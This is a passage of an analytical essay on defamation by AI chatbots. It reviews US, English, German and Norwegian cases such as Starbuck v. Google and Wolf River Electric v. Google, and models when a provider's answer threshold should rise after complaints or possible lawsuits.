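The last ground was damages. Walters conceded that he hadn't lost anything. He couldn't claim punitive damages because he hadn't asked OpenAI for a retraction, and the court wouldn't presume damages without actual malice because the statement involved a matter of public concern. The harm term in the threshold formula would be close to zero for this error, because only one person read the statement and he didn't believe it. The ruling therefore gives little idea of what a court would do for someone who had lost a home because of a false statement.

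### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, is relying on complaints he made before the statements he is suing over. He says he discovered in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google, and an employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department.

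The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he alleges Google's AI produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025, after both letters. They include claims of a conviction for assault, sexual abuse of a minor, and the stalking of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements are true.

In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so the decision is weak evidence that he will. The Georgia court also refused to dismiss Walters's claim, in January 2024, and he lost 16 months later.

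Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams found that it didn't settle the matter. The Georgia court had evidence of what the journalist knew and which warnings he had received. Adams had no evidence of what warnings, if any, Google had shown people who asked about Starbuck, so she left that question for later. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck says two people approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them. One asked whether women had really accused him of assault, which suggests she hadn't dismissed the answer as fiction.

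The stronger of Starbuck's two main arguments for actual malice is that the letters told Google about the problem and Google did nothing. But neither side gave the court copies of the letters, and Adams didn't know which false statements they mentioned. She held that Starbuck might still be able to show that the letters identified the same statements, that they reached the people responsible, and that those people could have acted. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) similarly suggests that continuing to publish after Google's executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods might be enough to show actual malice.

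Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the AI's output. Adams wasn't convinced that the legal department had no responsibility. If letters to the lawyers never counted, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints away from its engineers.

The other argument relies on Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI generated text admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe an AI that he himself says constantly gets the facts wrong. Adams called the theory sensational but wouldn't rule it out before either side had gathered evidence.

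These admissions are very weak evidence. Li and Shi found that models' reports of their own knowledge reflect patterns in their training text, and a chatbot asked about a conspiracy against the user may just write a plausible confession. Google's internal messages and usage logs would be much better evidence of what its staff intended and how many people saw the statements. If the case gets that far, those records could show whether the 2.8 million figure has any basis.

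### How a complaint changes the threshold

A complaint gives the provider reason to abstain, because it is evidence that the statement is false and makes fault easier to prove if the provider repeats the statement.

Suppose the chatbot is 80% sure that Tarrowby has a record, and he finds out and complains. If nine in ten falsely accused people would complain, compared with three in ten people who do have a record, his complaint reduces the probability that he has one to 57%. Suppose the complaint also raises his chance of winning a lawsuit over a false report from 1% to 50%. The provider's threshold then rises from 32% to 88%. The chatbot would have answered before the complaint, but afterwards it should abstain or look for better evidence.

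Courts still have to decide how much a complaint covers. If it covers only the exact statement, the provider can block that statement, but the model may still generate a false accusation about a different crime. The false accusations Starbuck listed range from sexual assault to shooting a man in the leg, so a filter for one would have missed most of the others. If a complaint covers every serious accusation against the same person, the provider needs a strict abstention threshold for all of them. The Georgia court rejected an even broader rule, under which a provider would be negligent if it knew that its model made mistakes.

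James Keene's case against Google could test these distinctions. Keene is an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained that month and again after another statement in June, and he says Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI.

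In January 2026, Google argued that the attached warnings would keep ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). In September, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to continue. According to Bot Mutiny, he found that the parties disputed whether a warning had appeared. He also treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice.

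Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He alleges that an AI Overview still described him as having a life sentence in June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, and that others described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Google had not responded as of 15 October. If Keene can prove both the apology and the June statement, Google will struggle to argue that nobody there knew the life sentence was false. The later descriptions are different claims, so an apology for the first error may not show that anyone knew about them.

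In two lawsuits, Sergii Grybniak, who founded a cryptocurrency business, alleges that AI systems from Google and X wrote that a court had found him responsible for deception, and that they continued after he told the companies about the mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud, and a court found that he had sold securities without registering them. He settled the case without admitting the allegations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) concludes that the SEC did believe he had committed fraud, but that no court had found that he did.

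When part of an accusation is true, h should include only the extra harm from the false part. If a false report of a fraud ruling harms Grybniak 2 points more than an accurate report of the SEC's accusation, and the other costs are the same as the landlord's, the full-cost threshold is 0.63. But an accurate version was available and probably just as useful to the reader, so there was little reason to take even a small risk with the false one.

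### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may be able to quantify its harm in dollars. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to the company, former customers explained that they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and alleges that none of the sources Google cited supported the claim.

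One customer allegedly ended a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive explained that the story was false. Wolf River claimed $24.7 million in losses for 2024, and in June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested these figures, which come from the plaintiff. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) puts the specific lost business alleged in the complaint at many hundreds of thousands of dollars, but still calls this case much stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River appears to have evidence of real losses and does not appear to be a public figure.

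Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline. A limited search found no later ruling.

We can roughly estimate h from the $150,000 contract. Suppose the company would have made a $15,000 profit on it, and one false summary in 20 loses the company a contract like this. The average harm is then $750 per false summary. If a correct summary is worth $50 to the customer, a false one costs him $50 and no summary costs him $25, the full-cost threshold is 91%. That is close to the landlord's 93%, but every input except the $150,000 is an assumption.

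Damages may still be a poor measure of the total harm. Some of Wolf River's customers presumably bought solar panels from another installer, whose gain offsets part of Wolf River's loss. Another tenant gets the flat that Tarrowby loses, but no one else's gain offsets the harm to his reputation. Defamation damages compensate the person or company described, without subtracting what competitors gain or adding what users lose, such as the extra money a customer pays a worse installer.

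### European claims

In Europe, the provider's state of mind can matter less. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, note that libel in English law is a strict liability wrong and doesn't require intention. A provider might argue that it isn't the publisher of an automated answer. An English court accepted this argument for Google's search results in 2009, even where someone had told Google about the problem. In a later case about content Google hosted, the Court of Appeal held that Google could become a publisher after notice. An Australian court rejected the automation argument altogether. Binns and Edwards doubt that the 2009 decision would protect a language model today.

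Binns and Edwards also explain why winning a libel case may not help much. A website quoted Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, on robot actors. He didn't remember expressing the opinion, and the website placed him at Cambridge. He and Edwards assume that a language model invented the quotation. Binns could sue the website, but its owner may be hard to find and have no money, and a victory wouldn't stop the model from producing the same words for someone else. They also object that libel law differs between countries and focuses on paying for past harm instead of preventing future harm.

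An injunction addresses future statements. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a court in Munich held Google responsible for false AI Overviews about two publishers. When users searched for the publishers' names with the word "scam", Google's AI answered that the publishers were known for dubious business practices. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the AI had confused them with other companies. The court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine.

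The ruling is a preliminary injunction under German law, and Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. If it stands, Google's threshold for those statements is in effect above 100%, because repeating them would bring a fine however confident the AI was. Before a court issues such an order, the prospect of an injunction gives a provider much less reason to be careful, apart from the cost of defending itself.

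People can also challenge false statements under data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask them to correct or erase errors. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, and included true details about his family and home town. The group asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the statement, adjust its model and pay a fine.

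An American defamation claim would face an obstacle because Holmen asked the question himself and would have to show that somebody else had received the same answer. Under the GDPR, he can complain about the inaccuracy without proving publication, fault or financial loss. A provider that took this duty of accuracy seriously would have to raise its threshold before anyone came to harm, and for minor details as well as accusations. The threshold formula would allow more guessing about a date of birth than about a murder, because a wrong date does almost no damage. A regulator that applied the duty equally to both would therefore make the chatbot abstain more than the harm justifies.

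Binns and Edwards think that the rights to correction and erasure may protect people better than libel law does. But correction and erasure are technically difficult because a model doesn't store its statement about Holmen in a record that an engineer can edit, and researchers are still studying how to remove such errors. Filters based on names can fail, and ChatGPT's blocked names showed how much harmless information they can remove. Both libel and data protection law also leave it to individuals to discover each error and act on it. Binns and Edwards conclude that society needs a more systemic approach, closer to environmental protection.

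### Errors that never reach a court

By June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy had counted nine claims of this kind in US courts. Bloomberg Government estimates that language models generate billions of statements a day. Nine lawsuits can't show how many of those statements falsely accuse someone, because the people who sue are far from typical of the people harmed.

People must discover what an AI wrote about them before they can sue. Wolf River heard from its customers, and Starbuck from people who approached him. Tarrowby's lower burden of proof would help him only if he could bring a case, and he may never find out what the chatbot wrote. Even if he did, he would need proof of what it wrote to someone else, a lawyer willing to take the case, and possibly an expert on how careful providers work.

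Suppose chatbots falsely accuse 50 public figures and 950 private people. If 60% of the public figures find out and 10% of those sue, they bring three lawsuits. If 2% of the private people find out and 5% of those sue, they bring about one. Private people would make up 95% of the victims but bring only about a quarter of the lawsuits.

People rarely sue over a wrong job title, so lawsuits also overstate the harm of a typical error, even though they greatly understate the number of errors. The public record of outcomes is incomplete too. Starbuck brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Government reports that most AI defamation cases have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before a court made a substantive ruling. The amounts companies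 pay in private settlements would be better evidence of the cost of an error than the sums plaintiffs demand.

A provider that considered only its legal costs would protect the wrong people. In the example, suppose half of the private people who sue recover 20 points, while public figures, who face a harder standard of proof, win only a quarter of their cases. The provider's threshold would be about 0.35 for an accusation against a public figure and 0.254 for one against Tarrowby, compared with 0.25 if nobody could sue.
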